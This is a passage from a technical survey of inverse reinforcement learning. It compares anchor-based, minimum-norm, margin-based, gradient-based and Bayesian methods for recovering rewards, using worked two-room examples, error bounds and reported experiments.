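The expression inside the expectation in step 2 is $V(s')$, written in terms of the anchor action. This removes the sum over actions from the Bellman equation, leaving the equation for an agent with only one action. Deep PQR solves this equation by repeated regression. It starts from 0, computes the right-hand side for each recorded transition in which the expert took the anchor action, fits a network to the results, and repeats with the new network.

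With "stay" as the anchor in both rooms, the estimates for the cold room rise from 0.80 to 1.21 and 1.41, approaching 1.61, and those for the warm room approach 0.22. Adding the gap of 1.39 to 1.61 gives a Q-value of 3.00 for moving out of the cold room. The warm room's soft value is 0.22 + 0.22 = 0.45, and subtracting half of it from 3.00 gives the reward for that move, 2.77.

Geng and colleagues prove that this reward is the true one if the anchor assumption holds and the observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities. When the transition probabilities are unknown, they bound the error and show that it falls as the sample grows. Kang defends the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is correct for behaviour in the original environment, where every choice of $V$ fits. But the assumption that staying earns nothing in either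 room is false for an expert that wants warmth, and the second row of the table shows the result of making it. If staying were still the anchor but had its correct rewards, 0 in the cold room and 2.77 in the warm one, the method would return the warmth reward.

### From an anchor to any known average

An anchor has to be an action that the expert takes fairly often, since step 2 learns only from transitions that contain it. Lars van der Laan, Nathan Kallus and Aurélien Bibaut lift this requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*. Their method, GenPQR, needs to know only an average of the rewards in each state:

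$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

The observer chooses the weights $\mu(a\mid s)$, which are the probabilities of a reference policy. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor again, and equal weights fix the plain average.

Averaging the soft inversion formula with these weights and moving the terms around gives an equation for $-V$:

$$-V(s)=\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\Big[\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(-V(s')\big)\Big].$$

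This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the value of the policy $\mu$ when the reward is $\log\pi-g$. The missing function is therefore the value of a known policy under a known reward, with its sign reversed. An agent that always stays in the cold room collects log 0.2 = −1.61 at every step, for a discounted total of −3.22, which is why $V(s_0)$ came out as 3.22. The whole method has three steps:

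1. **Classification.** Fit $\hat u(s,a)\approx\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with any classifier that outputs probabilities.
2. **Repeated regression.** Start with $\hat Q=0$. For each transition, compute $y=\hat u(s,a)-g(s)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\hat Q(s',a')$, and train a new $\hat Q$ to predict $y$ from $(s,a)$. Do this $K$ times.
3. **Reward.** Return $\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)\hat Q(s,a')+g(s)$.

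CSI also combines a classifier with a regression, but it keeps whatever offset between states the classifier's scores have. GenPQR uses its regression to replace that offset with the one the normalisation implies. It learns from every transition, whichever action the expert took, and has no separate regression for the reward.

The weights can also be the expert's own probabilities, $\mu=\pi$. The observer then needs the average reward the expert earns in each state, which a second data set can supply. In medicine, for instance, one data set might record which treatments doctors chose, and another might record how similar patients fared under standard care, but not which treatment each patient received.

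### How far errors spread

GenPQR comes with a reward-recovery guarantee, which neither CSI nor SCIRL has. In the bound below, errors are root-mean-square averages over the expert's states and actions, and $r$ is the reward that satisfies the normalisation:

$$\lVert \hat r-r\rVert\le\sqrt{C_{\mu/\pi}}\left\{\epsilon_Q+\left(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\epsilon_u\right\}.$$

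| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\epsilon_u$ | the error in the log-probabilities from the classifier |
| $\epsilon_Q$ | the error that the repeated regression adds |
| $C_{\mu/\pi}$ | the largest ratio $\mu(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$, which is high if the reference policy favours actions that the expert rarely takes |
| $C_{\text{cov}}$ | $C_{\mu/\pi}$ times two further ratios, which compare the states that the reference policy visits in the long run with those in the data |

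In the two-room example with "stay" as the anchor, the expert stays in the cold room only a fifth of the time, so $C_{\mu/\pi}$ is 5. If the data reflect the expert's long-run behaviour, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is also 5, and an error in the log-probabilities may grow by a factor of up to 7.2. With $\mu=\pi$, both constants are 1 and the factor is 2. A discount factor of 0.99 would raise the factor of 2 to 100.

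Log-probabilities are hard to estimate for rare actions. With "stay" fixed at 0, the reward for leaving the cold room is twice the logarithm of the odds of leaving. If the expert's frequency of leaving rises from 80 to 81 per cent, this reward rises by 0.13, but a rise from 98 to 99 per cent increases it by 1.4. An action that never appears in the data has an estimated log-probability of minus infinity. The full bound for GenPQR therefore contains a factor $1/\sqrt{\underline p}$, where $\underline p$ is a lower limit on all the action probabilities. In practice, users clip small probabilities. The method therefore works worst for the nearly optimal experts that CSI and SCIRL assume.

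Repeated regression can also fail by itself. Kang gives an example in which state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, all rewards are 0 and the discount factor is 0.99. The model has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the states values of $\theta$ and $2\theta$, so it can represent the true values exactly with $\theta=0$. But if 99 per cent of the data come from state 1, each round of regression multiplies $\theta$ by about 1.94, so any nonzero initial error grows without limit. The bound for GenPQR accounts for this by including in $\epsilon_Q$ a term for how badly the chosen function class can miss the target of a regression step. This term cannot be measured from the data alone.

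### Experiments with known rewards

The experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* use a simulated environment with a known reward, adapted from Geng and colleagues' work. Each state has five continuous variables, there are five actions, the discount factor is 0.9, and the anchor action has a reward of 0. The first comparison gave Deep PQR and GenPQR the same estimated policy, so any difference in their results came from the later steps. The table shows the recovered reward's mean squared error and its correlation with the true reward, averaged over 100 runs.

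| Trajectories | Anchor's share of the data | Deep PQR: error | GenPQR: error | Deep PQR: correlation | GenPQR: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR has a large advantage over Deep PQR when the anchor action is rare and almost none when it is common, which is consistent with the number of usable transitions explaining the difference. Increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut the anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. Deep PQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

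A second comparison, with 1,000 trajectories, varied the policy estimate. GenPQR had an error of 0.37 with plain behavioural cloning, against 0.63 with the adversarial estimate that Geng and colleagues had preferred, and the whole procedure took less than a fifth of the time. The raw reward $\log\pi$ explains the behaviour as well as any other reward, but its error of 3.40 was the worst of all the methods tested. Most of GenPQR's improvement over $\log\pi$ therefore comes from the normalisation.

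The last experiment, with 20 actions, tested combining two data sets. GenPQR had an error of 0.21 when it used 5,000 additional trajectories that showed outcomes without actions, and 0.44 with the anchor alone. Deep PQR had an error of 2.25. Giving GenPQR only 100 additional outcome trajectories did not help.

The experimental setup favours the method. The simulated expert is soft and the anchor earns 0, as the method assumes, so the experiments measure only estimation error and not the error a false assumption would add. The regressions are also easier because the transitions are deterministic, apart from random resets at the edge of the state space.

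### The smallest reward that fits

An observer who knows none of the rewards can still choose $V$ by a rule. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the reward with the smallest mean square over the expert's long-run states and actions. In the cold room, this reward is −0.22 for moving and −1.33 for staying. In the warm room, it is −0.78 for moving and 0.33 for staying. A soft agent with this reward would pick warmth 30 per cent of the time after the rewiring. Belomestny and colleagues call it a canonical representative of the rewards that fit, and do not claim that it is the expert's own.

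Choosing the smallest reward is stable because it is an orthogonal projection, which never makes an error larger. Errors in the log-probabilities therefore carry over to the reward without the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that an anchor can introduce.

This lets Belomestny and colleagues work out how much data the two-step approach needs. They assume that the states fill a $d$-dimensional cube, that the soft Q-function has smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of times one can differentiate it), and that the data are one long trajectory from an expert that does not get stuck in one part of the cube. If the first step fits a suitable neural network by maximum likelihood, then, up to logarithmic factors and constants, the mean squared error of the reward after $N$ steps is at most of order

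$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,|A|\,\tau}{N}\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps that the expert needs to forget where it started. With $\beta=2$ and four state variables, the exponent is 1/2, and halving the error takes four times as much data. With 20 variables the exponent is 1/6, and halving the error takes 64 times as much.

No other method can do much better. Belomestny and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound, a limit on the worst-case error of every possible estimator, that depends on $N$ in the same way. The bound applies to a slightly different target because it assumes the function $V$ is already fixed. Even when fixing $V$ removes the ambiguity, the difficulty of estimating the action probabilities accounts for the whole rate.

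The upper bound applies to a calculation that uses the exact transition probabilities and the expert's exact long-run distribution. Both are usually unknown, so Belomestny and colleagues construct an estimator that represents the transitions with $m$ basis functions and updates its coefficients as it processes the trajectory. This adds errors, including one that falls only as $m^{-\beta/d}$ and does carry a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

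IQ-Learn, which introduced the inverse soft Bellman operator to machine learning in 2021, had already relied on a preference for small rewards. It trains a soft Q-function directly and reads the reward $r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')]$ off it, where $V_Q$ is the soft value that $Q$ implies. In its simplest version it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[r_Q(s,a)\right]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_Q(s_0)\right]-\frac{\lambda}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[r_Q(s,a)^2\right].$$

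Kang shows that along the expert's trajectories the differences $V_Q(s)-\gamma V_Q(s')$ cancel, leaving only the value of the starting state. The first two terms therefore add up to the average log-probability that $Q$ gives to the expert's actions, which is the objective of behavioural cloning. Adding any function of the state to $Q$ leaves this average unchanged, so only the penalty on squared rewards distinguishes between shaped versions of the reward. With a small $\lambda$, IQ-Learn in effect looks for the same kind of smallest reward as Belomestny and colleagues. Kang concludes that IQ-Learn can fit the expert's policy but cannot identify its reward without a further normalisation.

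Some later work on inverse Q-learning addresses only imitation. Belomestny and colleagues mention a method that guarantees good imitation from recorded data if a known class of functions can represent the policies' Q-functions. Other work has supplied the missing normalisation.

### Fitting the frequencies and the anchor together

Kang and colleagues also train a soft Q-function directly, but they add the anchor to the objective:

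$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf{1}\{a=a_A\}\big(g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')\mid s,a_A]-Q(s,a_A)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\pi_Q$ is the soft policy that $Q$ implies, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{a=a_A\}$ is 1 when the expert took the anchor action and 0 otherwise. The first term determines the differences in $Q$ between actions in the same state, and the second determines the level of $Q$ in each state using the Bellman equation for the anchor action, the only action whose reward the observer knows. Since no step depends on the finished result of another, the method avoids the repeated regressions that can diverge.

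Replacing the inner expectation with the one next state in the data biases the squared error, as it does RCAL's penalty, by adding $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V_Q(s')$. In the example given for RCAL, where an action leads equally often to states worth 1 and 2, this adds 0.0625 to a true error of 0. To remove the bias, Kang and colleagues train a second function $\zeta(s,a)$ to predict $V_Q(s')$ and subtract $\gamma^2$ times its mean squared error. In the example, $\zeta$ converges to 1.5 and its mean squared error is 0.25, so the amount subtracted is 0.0625.

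The GLADIUS algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves $\zeta$ and one that improves $Q$. At the end, the reward is $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$. The observer never has to estimate the transition probabilities.

The objective is not convex, but Kang and colleagues prove that it satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. The gradient can therefore be small only where the objective is close to its minimum, so gradient steps cannot stall at a bad solution. The algorithm approaches the true soft Q-function at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ in the number of gradient steps $T$, with a statistical error of order $N^{-1/2}$ in the number of samples $N$. This error shrinks faster than that of Belomestny and colleagues because Kang and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the true function belongs to a known parametrised family. Kang's lecture note adds a condition on how the outputs respond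 to the parameters. Linear models with independent features satisfy it, as do smooth neural networks if they are wide enough and their parameters stay close to their starting values.

Kang and colleagues tested the algorithm on Rust's bus-engine problem and on a version with many more state variables. It matched or outperformed existing methods on both. It was most useful in the larger version, where many standard methods become infeasible because they must estimate transition probabilities.

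## Searching for rewards that make the expert's policy optimal

Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm starts from the conditions a reward must meet for the expert's policy to be optimal, and chooses one of the rewards that meet them. It does not fit scores to the expert's actions.

### A linear condition on the reward

Ng and Russell began with rewards that depend only on the state. Let the vector $R$ list the reward of each state. Let $P_E$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. The derivation that Oh gives in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes three steps:

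1. The expert's values satisfy $V=R+\gamma P_EV$, so $V=(I-\gamma P_E)^{-1}R$.
2. The expert is optimal exactly when no single deviation raises its return, that is, when $R+\gamma P_EV\ge R+\gamma P_aV$ in every state and for every action $a$.
3. The immediate reward is the same on both sides and cancels. Dividing by $\gamma$ and substituting for $V$ leaves

$$(P_E-P_a)(I-\gamma P_E)^{-1}R\ge0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

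In the two rooms, the expert's action always leads to the warm room and the other action, $a$, to the cold one, so both rows of $P_E-P_a$ are (−1, 1). Multiplying either row by the inverse matrix from SCIRL, which has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), gives (−1, 1) again. The condition therefore reduces to $r_1\ge r_0$, which means the warm room must be at least as rewarding as the cold one.

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell used two criteria, which The Gradient describes as heuristics. The expert's action should beat the next best action by as much as possible, and the rewards should be small. Both fit into one linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

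$$\max_R\;\sum_s\min_{a\ne\pi_E(s)}\left[(P_E-P_a)(I-\gamma P_E)^{-1}R\right]_s-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|,$$

subject to the optimality condition and to $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$. Without the bound, doubling the reward would double the margin for ever.

If $R_{\max}$ is 1, the objective in the two rooms is $2(r_1-r_0)-\lambda(|r_0|+|r_1|)$. Starting from zero, raising the warm room's reward $r_1$ or lowering the cold room's reward $r_0$ by one unit changes the objective by $2-\lambda$. The programme therefore returns −1 for the cold room and +1 for the warm one when $\lambda$ is below 2, and zero for both when $\lambda$ is above 2. The right $\lambda$ cannot be inferred from the expert's behaviour.

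As with SCIRL, the reward of −1 and +1 also works in the rewired rooms, but only because it cannot depend on the action. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restricts rewards to states too, because observers usually know little about the value of individual actions and a reward on actions could overfit.

The method inverts one matrix and solves one linear programme, without solving the forward problem. If the observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy, the expert's shortfall under the recovered reward is 0. The zero reward also satisfies this guarantee, as it does any guarantee that the expert is optimal.

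An observer with only trajectories cannot write out the condition for every state. For this case, Ng and Russell assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and compare the expert's estimated return with the returns of a growing list of other policies. In each round, the algorithm picks the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of the policies on the list, solves the forward problem for those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the list. Suppose the list starts with a policy that always stays, and every trajectory starts in the cold room. The expert spends 1 discounted step in the cold room and 1 in the other room, while the policy that always stays spends 2 in the cold room and 0 in the other. The best weights between −1 and 1 are therefore −1 for the cold room and +1 for the other, and solving the forward problem with them gives the expert's policy. Lecture slides from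 Brown University (2024) call this version an important first step, but not very practical or efficient.

### Separating hyperplanes

The optimality condition also has a geometric form, which Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use to find out how much data the problem needs. For each state $s$ and each action $a$ that the expert does not take there, the condition contains a row of numbers $f_{s,a}$ and requires $f_{s,a}\cdot R\ge0$. Treat each row as a point in a space with one dimension per state. A reward $R$ then defines a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to $R$, and it fits if all the points lie on one side. The position of the origin relative to the points' convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them, determines which rewards exist:

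- **Origin inside the hull.** No hyperplane has all the points on one side, so no nonzero reward fits.
- **Origin on the boundary.** Some nonzero rewards fit, but under each of them another action ties with the expert's in at least one state.
- **Origin outside the hull.** Infinitely many rewards fit, and some make the expert's policy the only optimal one.

Constant rewards always fit, so the origin can never be strictly inside the hull. The classification makes sense only when constant rewards are excluded. In the two-room example, both points are at (−1, 1), so the origin is outside. The expert that switches rooms at every step, for which SCIRL returned the zero reward, has points at (−2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −2/3). The origin lies between them, so only constant rewards fit.

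When the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, the points move slightly. If the origin is on the boundary, the smallest error can move it inside or outside, so no finite amount of data is enough. Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume *β-strict separability*: some reward $R^*$ whose absolute values sum to 1 gives $f_{s,a}\cdot R^*\ge\beta>0$ for every point. They then solve

$$\min_R\;\sum_s|R(s)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat f_{s,a}\cdot R\ge1\text{ for every }s\text{ and }a\ne\pi_E(s),$$

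where $\hat f$ is the estimated point. This is a form of support vector machine, a classifier that separates points with as wide a margin as possible. SCIRL imposes similar constraints at the states in the expert's data, but tolerates violations. In the two rooms, the constraint is $r_1-r_0\ge1$, and $\beta$ can be as large as 1. The warmth reward is a solution, as are −0.5 and 0.5. The zero reward is not.

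The proof that this works is short. Suppose no coordinate of any point is off by more than $\varepsilon<\beta$. Then $\hat f\cdot R^*\ge\beta-\varepsilon$, so $R^*/(\beta-\varepsilon)$ meets all the constraints. The solution $\hat R$ is at least as small, so its absolute values sum to at most $1/(\beta-\varepsilon)$. Replacing the estimated points with the true ones changes each product by at most $\varepsilon$ times that sum:

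$$f_{s,a}\cdot\hat R\;\ge\;1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta-\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon\le\beta/2$, the right-hand side is at least 0, so the expert is exactly optimal for $\hat R$ under the true transition probabilities. The bounds for CSI and SCIRL, by contrast, allow the expert to be somewhat suboptimal.

It remains to count the samples needed to make $\varepsilon$ this small. Let $n$ be the number of states, $k$ the number of actions, and $d$ the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. Suppose the agent can reach every state in one step from the starting state with probability at least $\alpha$. Komanduru and Honorio prove that the method succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of samples is at least

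$$\frac{64}{\alpha\beta^2}\left(\frac{(d-1)\gamma+1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)^2\log\frac{4nk}{\delta}.$$

An earlier version of the paper had $n$ in place of $d$, which is much worse if each action has only a few possible outcomes. The observer usually doesn't know $\beta$, but can check the result afterwards. If the absolute values of $\hat R$ sum to well below $1/\varepsilon$, then with high probability the expert's policy is optimal for $\hat R$.

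Ng and Russell's programme has no such protection because it maximises the sum of the margins over states and only requires each margin to be non-negative. Suppose raising the reward of some state by 1 increases the expert's margin by 3 in one state and reduces it by 1 in another. If the penalty on reward size is small, the programme raises that reward until the reward reaches its bound or the shrinking margin falls to zero. A margin that is zero under the estimated probabilities may be negative under the true ones.

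Komanduru and Honorio compared the two programmes on randomly generated environments with 5, 7 and 10 states and as many actions, using transitions from random actions. They counted how often the expert's policy was optimal for the recovered reward under the true transition probabilities. The support vector method succeeded in almost every trial once it had enough samples, while the linear programme succeeded far less often. The environments had a $\beta$ of about 0.0032, which by itself multiplies the bound by almost 100,000 compared with the two rooms. But their discount factor was only 0.1, so rewards more than a step or two away hardly mattered. With five possible next states, raising the discount factor alone to 0.9 would multiply the bound by about 70,000.

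### Gradients through the optimal Q-function

Both programmes take the expert's policy as given in every state, and a single inconsistent choice can leave only constant rewards. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, a paper that first appeared in 2007, instead look for the reward whose policy disagrees least with the expert's observed choices. For a reward $r_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, they compute the optimal Q-function and turn it into action probabilities:

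$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{b\,Q^*_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{b\,Q^*_\theta(s,a')}}.$$

A larger $b$ makes the choices closer to greedy. Unlike the soft expert, this model uses the ordinary maximum in $Q^*_\theta$, so the agent chooses with some randomness but values each action as if all its later choices were optimal. The method minimises the squared difference between $\pi_\theta$ and the expert's action frequencies, weighted by how often the expert visited each state.

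Gradient descent on this loss requires the derivative of $Q^*_\theta$. A small change in $\theta$ does not change which action is best unless two actions tie, so one can differentiate the Bellman equation with the greedy policy $\pi$ held fixed. The derivative $\varphi$ then satisfies its own fixed-point equation:

$$\varphi(s,a)=\frac{\partial r_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta}+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\varphi(s',a').$$

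This is the equation for the Q-function of $\pi$, with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. Each step of the search therefore solves one forward problem to find $\pi$, then evaluates $\pi$ once for each parameter. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\varphi$ consists of feature expectations, as in SCIRL, but for the optimal policy under the candidate reward instead of the expert's policy.

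Suppose the reward is 0 in the cold room and $\theta$ in the warm one. When $\theta$ is positive, staying in the warm room has a Q-value of $2\theta$. Its derivative is 2, the discounted number of steps the agent spends there. When $\theta$ is negative, the agent leaves at the next opportunity, and the Q-value is $1.5\theta$. At $\theta=0$, all actions tie and the derivative does not exist. Neu and Szepesvári prove that the points without a derivative have measure zero if the reward is differentiable in $\theta$ with bounded derivatives, so a search will hardly ever land on one.

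Kinks like this one can also make the loss non-convex, so in larger problems gradient descent may stop at a local minimum that isn't global. For linear rewards, $Q^*_\theta$ is the maximum of many linear functions of $\theta$, one for each policy, so it is convex. But the loss depends on differences between Q-values, and a difference between convex functions need not be convex. Suppose the expert, before entering the rooms, chose to start in the warm room rather than take an exit that earns nothing. The value of that choice is $\theta$ when $\theta$ is positive and $0.5\theta$ when it is negative. If $b=1$, the negative log-probability of the choice has a slope of −0.25 just below $\theta=0$ and −0.5 just above it. A convex function's slope never falls, so this loss is not convex.

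Different parameters can also produce almost the same policy, which leaves flat regions where ordinary gradient steps make little progress. Neu and Szepesvári therefore use natural gradients, which measure a step's length by how much it changes the policy. The search then follows nearly the same path regardless of the features' units.

They tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid whose reward was a weighted sum of five features, using ten trajectories of 100 steps. The table gives the mean squared difference between the recovered and expert policies. RPROP is a rule for adapting the step size, and "max margin" is a trajectory-matching algorithm.

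| Features given to the method | Natural gradients | RPROP | Plain gradients | Max margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Linear mixtures of the true ones | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| The true ones with random noise | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

Natural gradients helped most when the features were mixed or noisy. The comparison with max margin is less informative, because it measures the quantity that the gradient methods minimise, while trajectory matching aims for an equal return. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) nevertheless rank policy matching among the algorithms with the best results across applications. Policy matching guarantees nothing about the reward it finds, and Neu and Szepesvári consider having to solve so many forward problems a significant barrier. They suggest running the two searches in parallel,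 since a small change in the reward changes the optimal Q-values only slightly.

Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the kinks by replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth approximation. One of their two versions is the soft expert's smooth maximum, with $1/k$ in place of $\sigma$. It differs from the true maximum by at most $\log|A|/k$, which for two actions is 0.69 when $k=1$ and 0.07 when $k=10$. The derivative now exists everywhere, including at ties, and satisfies the same fixed-point equation as before, except that $\pi$ chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{kQ(s,a)}$. If $k=b$, the whole model is the same as the soft expert's.

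Li and colleagues maximise the probability of the observed actions. They first say this objective is convex for linear rewards, but the exit example contradicts this, and they later acknowledge that the objective is not convex with the smoothed Q-function. Their algorithm starts from several random points and keeps the reward that gives the observed actions the highest probability. Each step runs one iterative procedure to convergence to compute the Q-function and another to compute its gradient. In two simulated environments, their method with a linear reward was about as accurate as an existing method with a non-linear one.

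*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Policy Gradient Minimization* avoids solving the forward problem. It fits a parametrised policy to the expert, then looks for the reward that brings the gradient of the policy's return closest to zero. An optimal policy has a gradient of zero because no small change can improve it, but a policy with a gradient of zero is not always optimal. The zero reward also makes the gradient vanish for every policy, so this method, too, needs a normalisation.

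### Margins that grow with the mistake

Maximum margin planning keeps the idea of a margin but has a convex objective. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) developed it in *Maximum Margin Planning* for mobile robots that plan routes over a map. A designer can often demonstrate a good route but finds it much harder to specify the cost of each kind of terrain.

The method compares whole policies. Let $\mu$ list how often a policy takes each action in each state, and let $F$ contain the features of each state-action pair, so that the policy's total reward under weights $w$ is $w^\top F\mu$. A second list, $\ell$, gives a cost to each state-action pair that departs from the demonstration. The expert should beat every other policy by at least that policy's total cost $\ell^\top\mu$, so a route that strays far has to look much worse than one that strays a little. For one demonstration, the method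 minimises

$$c(w)=\max_\mu\left[w^\top F\mu+\ell^\top\mu\right]-w^\top F\mu_E+\frac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The maximum is convex in $w$, and the expert's total is linear in $w$ because the expert's policy is fixed. The objective is therefore convex, unlike the policy-matching objective, which subtracts optimal Q-values.

At each step, the algorithm solves one forward problem per map, with $\ell$ added to the reward. This term rewards departures from the demonstration, so the solution is the policy that violates the margin most. The algorithm then lowers the weights of features that this policy collects more of than the expert, and raises the others. Any planner can solve the forward problem, including fast route-finding algorithms such as A*.

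Suppose the expert starts in the cold room, the features mark the two rooms, and each departure from the expert's actions adds a loss of 1. With zero weights, the policy that collects the most is to stay in the cold room forever. Its discounted visits to the cold and warm rooms are (2, 0), while the expert's are (1, 1), so a step of size 1 gives weights of −1 and +1. These are the smallest weights that satisfy every margin, and they minimise the objective if $\lambda$ is at most 1. A $\lambda$ of 4 shrinks them to −0.25 and +0.25. No $\lambda$ brings them to zero because the penalty is squared, whereas the penalty in Ng and Russell's programme can.

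The algorithm converges to the minimum of $c$ if its step size shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. A small constant step size makes it approach the minimum faster, but it reaches only a region around it. Ratliff and colleagues also bound the method's error in predicting a series of demonstrations on different maps. If the features have norm at most 1 and some weights $w^*$ satisfy every margin, a suitable $\lambda$ gives an average loss over $n$ maps of at most $\lVert w^*\rVert\sqrt{(1+\ln n)/n}$. For a $w^*$ of length 1, this is 0.24 after 100 maps and 0.03 after 10,000. The bound limits disagreement with the demonstrations but doesn't limit how far the recovered reward is from the true one.

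In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues demonstrated two driving styles on the same part of a map, one that kept to the roads and one that was stealthier. The costs learned from each style produced similar behaviour in another part of the map. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) extended the method with boosting.

### A distribution over rewards

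Ramachandran and Amir keep all the candidates and give each a probability. They start from a prior distribution over rewards and use the expert's actions as evidence. If each observation is independent given the reward, the posterior is

$$\Pr(R\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;\Pr(R)\prod_i\frac{e^{b\,Q^*_R(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_ae^{b\,Q^*_R(s_i,a)}}.$$

The choice model is the same as in policy matching, and $b$ measures the observer's confidence that the expert chooses well. The prior can be uniform, or it can favour either rewards near zero or a few high rewards that mark goals. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior in which neighbouring states have related rewards.

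They treat the denominator in their own formula as a constant, although it depends on the reward. This matters even in the two-room example, where the expert's Q-values after one observation in each room add up to 3 under the warmth reward and 4 under a reward of 1 in both rooms. Without the denominator, the constant reward would be more probable under a uniform prior, even though it makes every action equally good and so can't explain the expert's choices. Li and colleagues include the denominator.

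Ramachandran and Amir state that, in this framework, Ng and Russell's programme returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known. The logarithm of this prior falls in proportion to the absolute size of the rewards. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that most earlier algorithms amount to finding a most probable reward in a model of this kind, and give a gradient method for finding it.

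Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean because, when a posterior has several peaks, the highest may be unrepresentative. Suppose the prior on each room's reward is uniform between −1 and 1 and the observer is certain that the expert is optimal. The posterior is then uniform over the triangle in which $r_1\ge r_0$, and its mean is −1/3 for the cold room and 1/3 for the warm one. This mean reward also makes the expert's policy optimal, since Ng and Russell's condition is linear and any average of rewards that satisfy it also satisfies it.

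Optimising the posterior mean reward also minimises expected loss under the posterior. For any fixed policy, the value is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value. This guarantee depends on the quality of the prior and the choice model. Under a uniform prior on four action rewards, no amount of observation in the original rooms would distinguish warmth from fines.

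Computing the mean exactly is too hard, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by random sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of rewards:

1. Propose a neighbouring reward, which differs slightly from the current one.
2. Evaluate the current optimal policy under the proposed reward. If some action now beats the policy's choice, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps.
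3. Move to the proposed reward with a probability that depends on how its posterior probability compares with the current one's.

The average of the rewards the sampler visits approaches the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior over the rewards of $N$ states, the sampler takes on the order of $N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps to get within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior, provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks like $1/N$. They regard this condition as harmless because multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves optimal policies unchanged, but it changes the action probabilities, which depend on the product of $b$ and the reward. The proof also assumes as many observations as states. Under both assumptions, the data can change the relative probability of any two rewards by only a constant factor, so the theorem guarantees fast sampling only when the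 data provide little information about the reward.

In experiments on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the posterior mean was closer to the true reward than the output of Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. The simulated experts were a learner stopped before it became optimal and an agent that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Part of the advantage therefore comes from allowing for the expert's mistakes, which Ng and Russell's algorithm does not do.

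*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* groups the Bayesian method with maximum margin planning and natural gradients because all three assume the observer can repeatedly solve forward problems. The more recent *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler that avoids solving a forward problem at every step by moving through the space of Q-functions and computing the reward from each one.

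## Searching for rewards whose optimal behaviour matches the expert's trajectories

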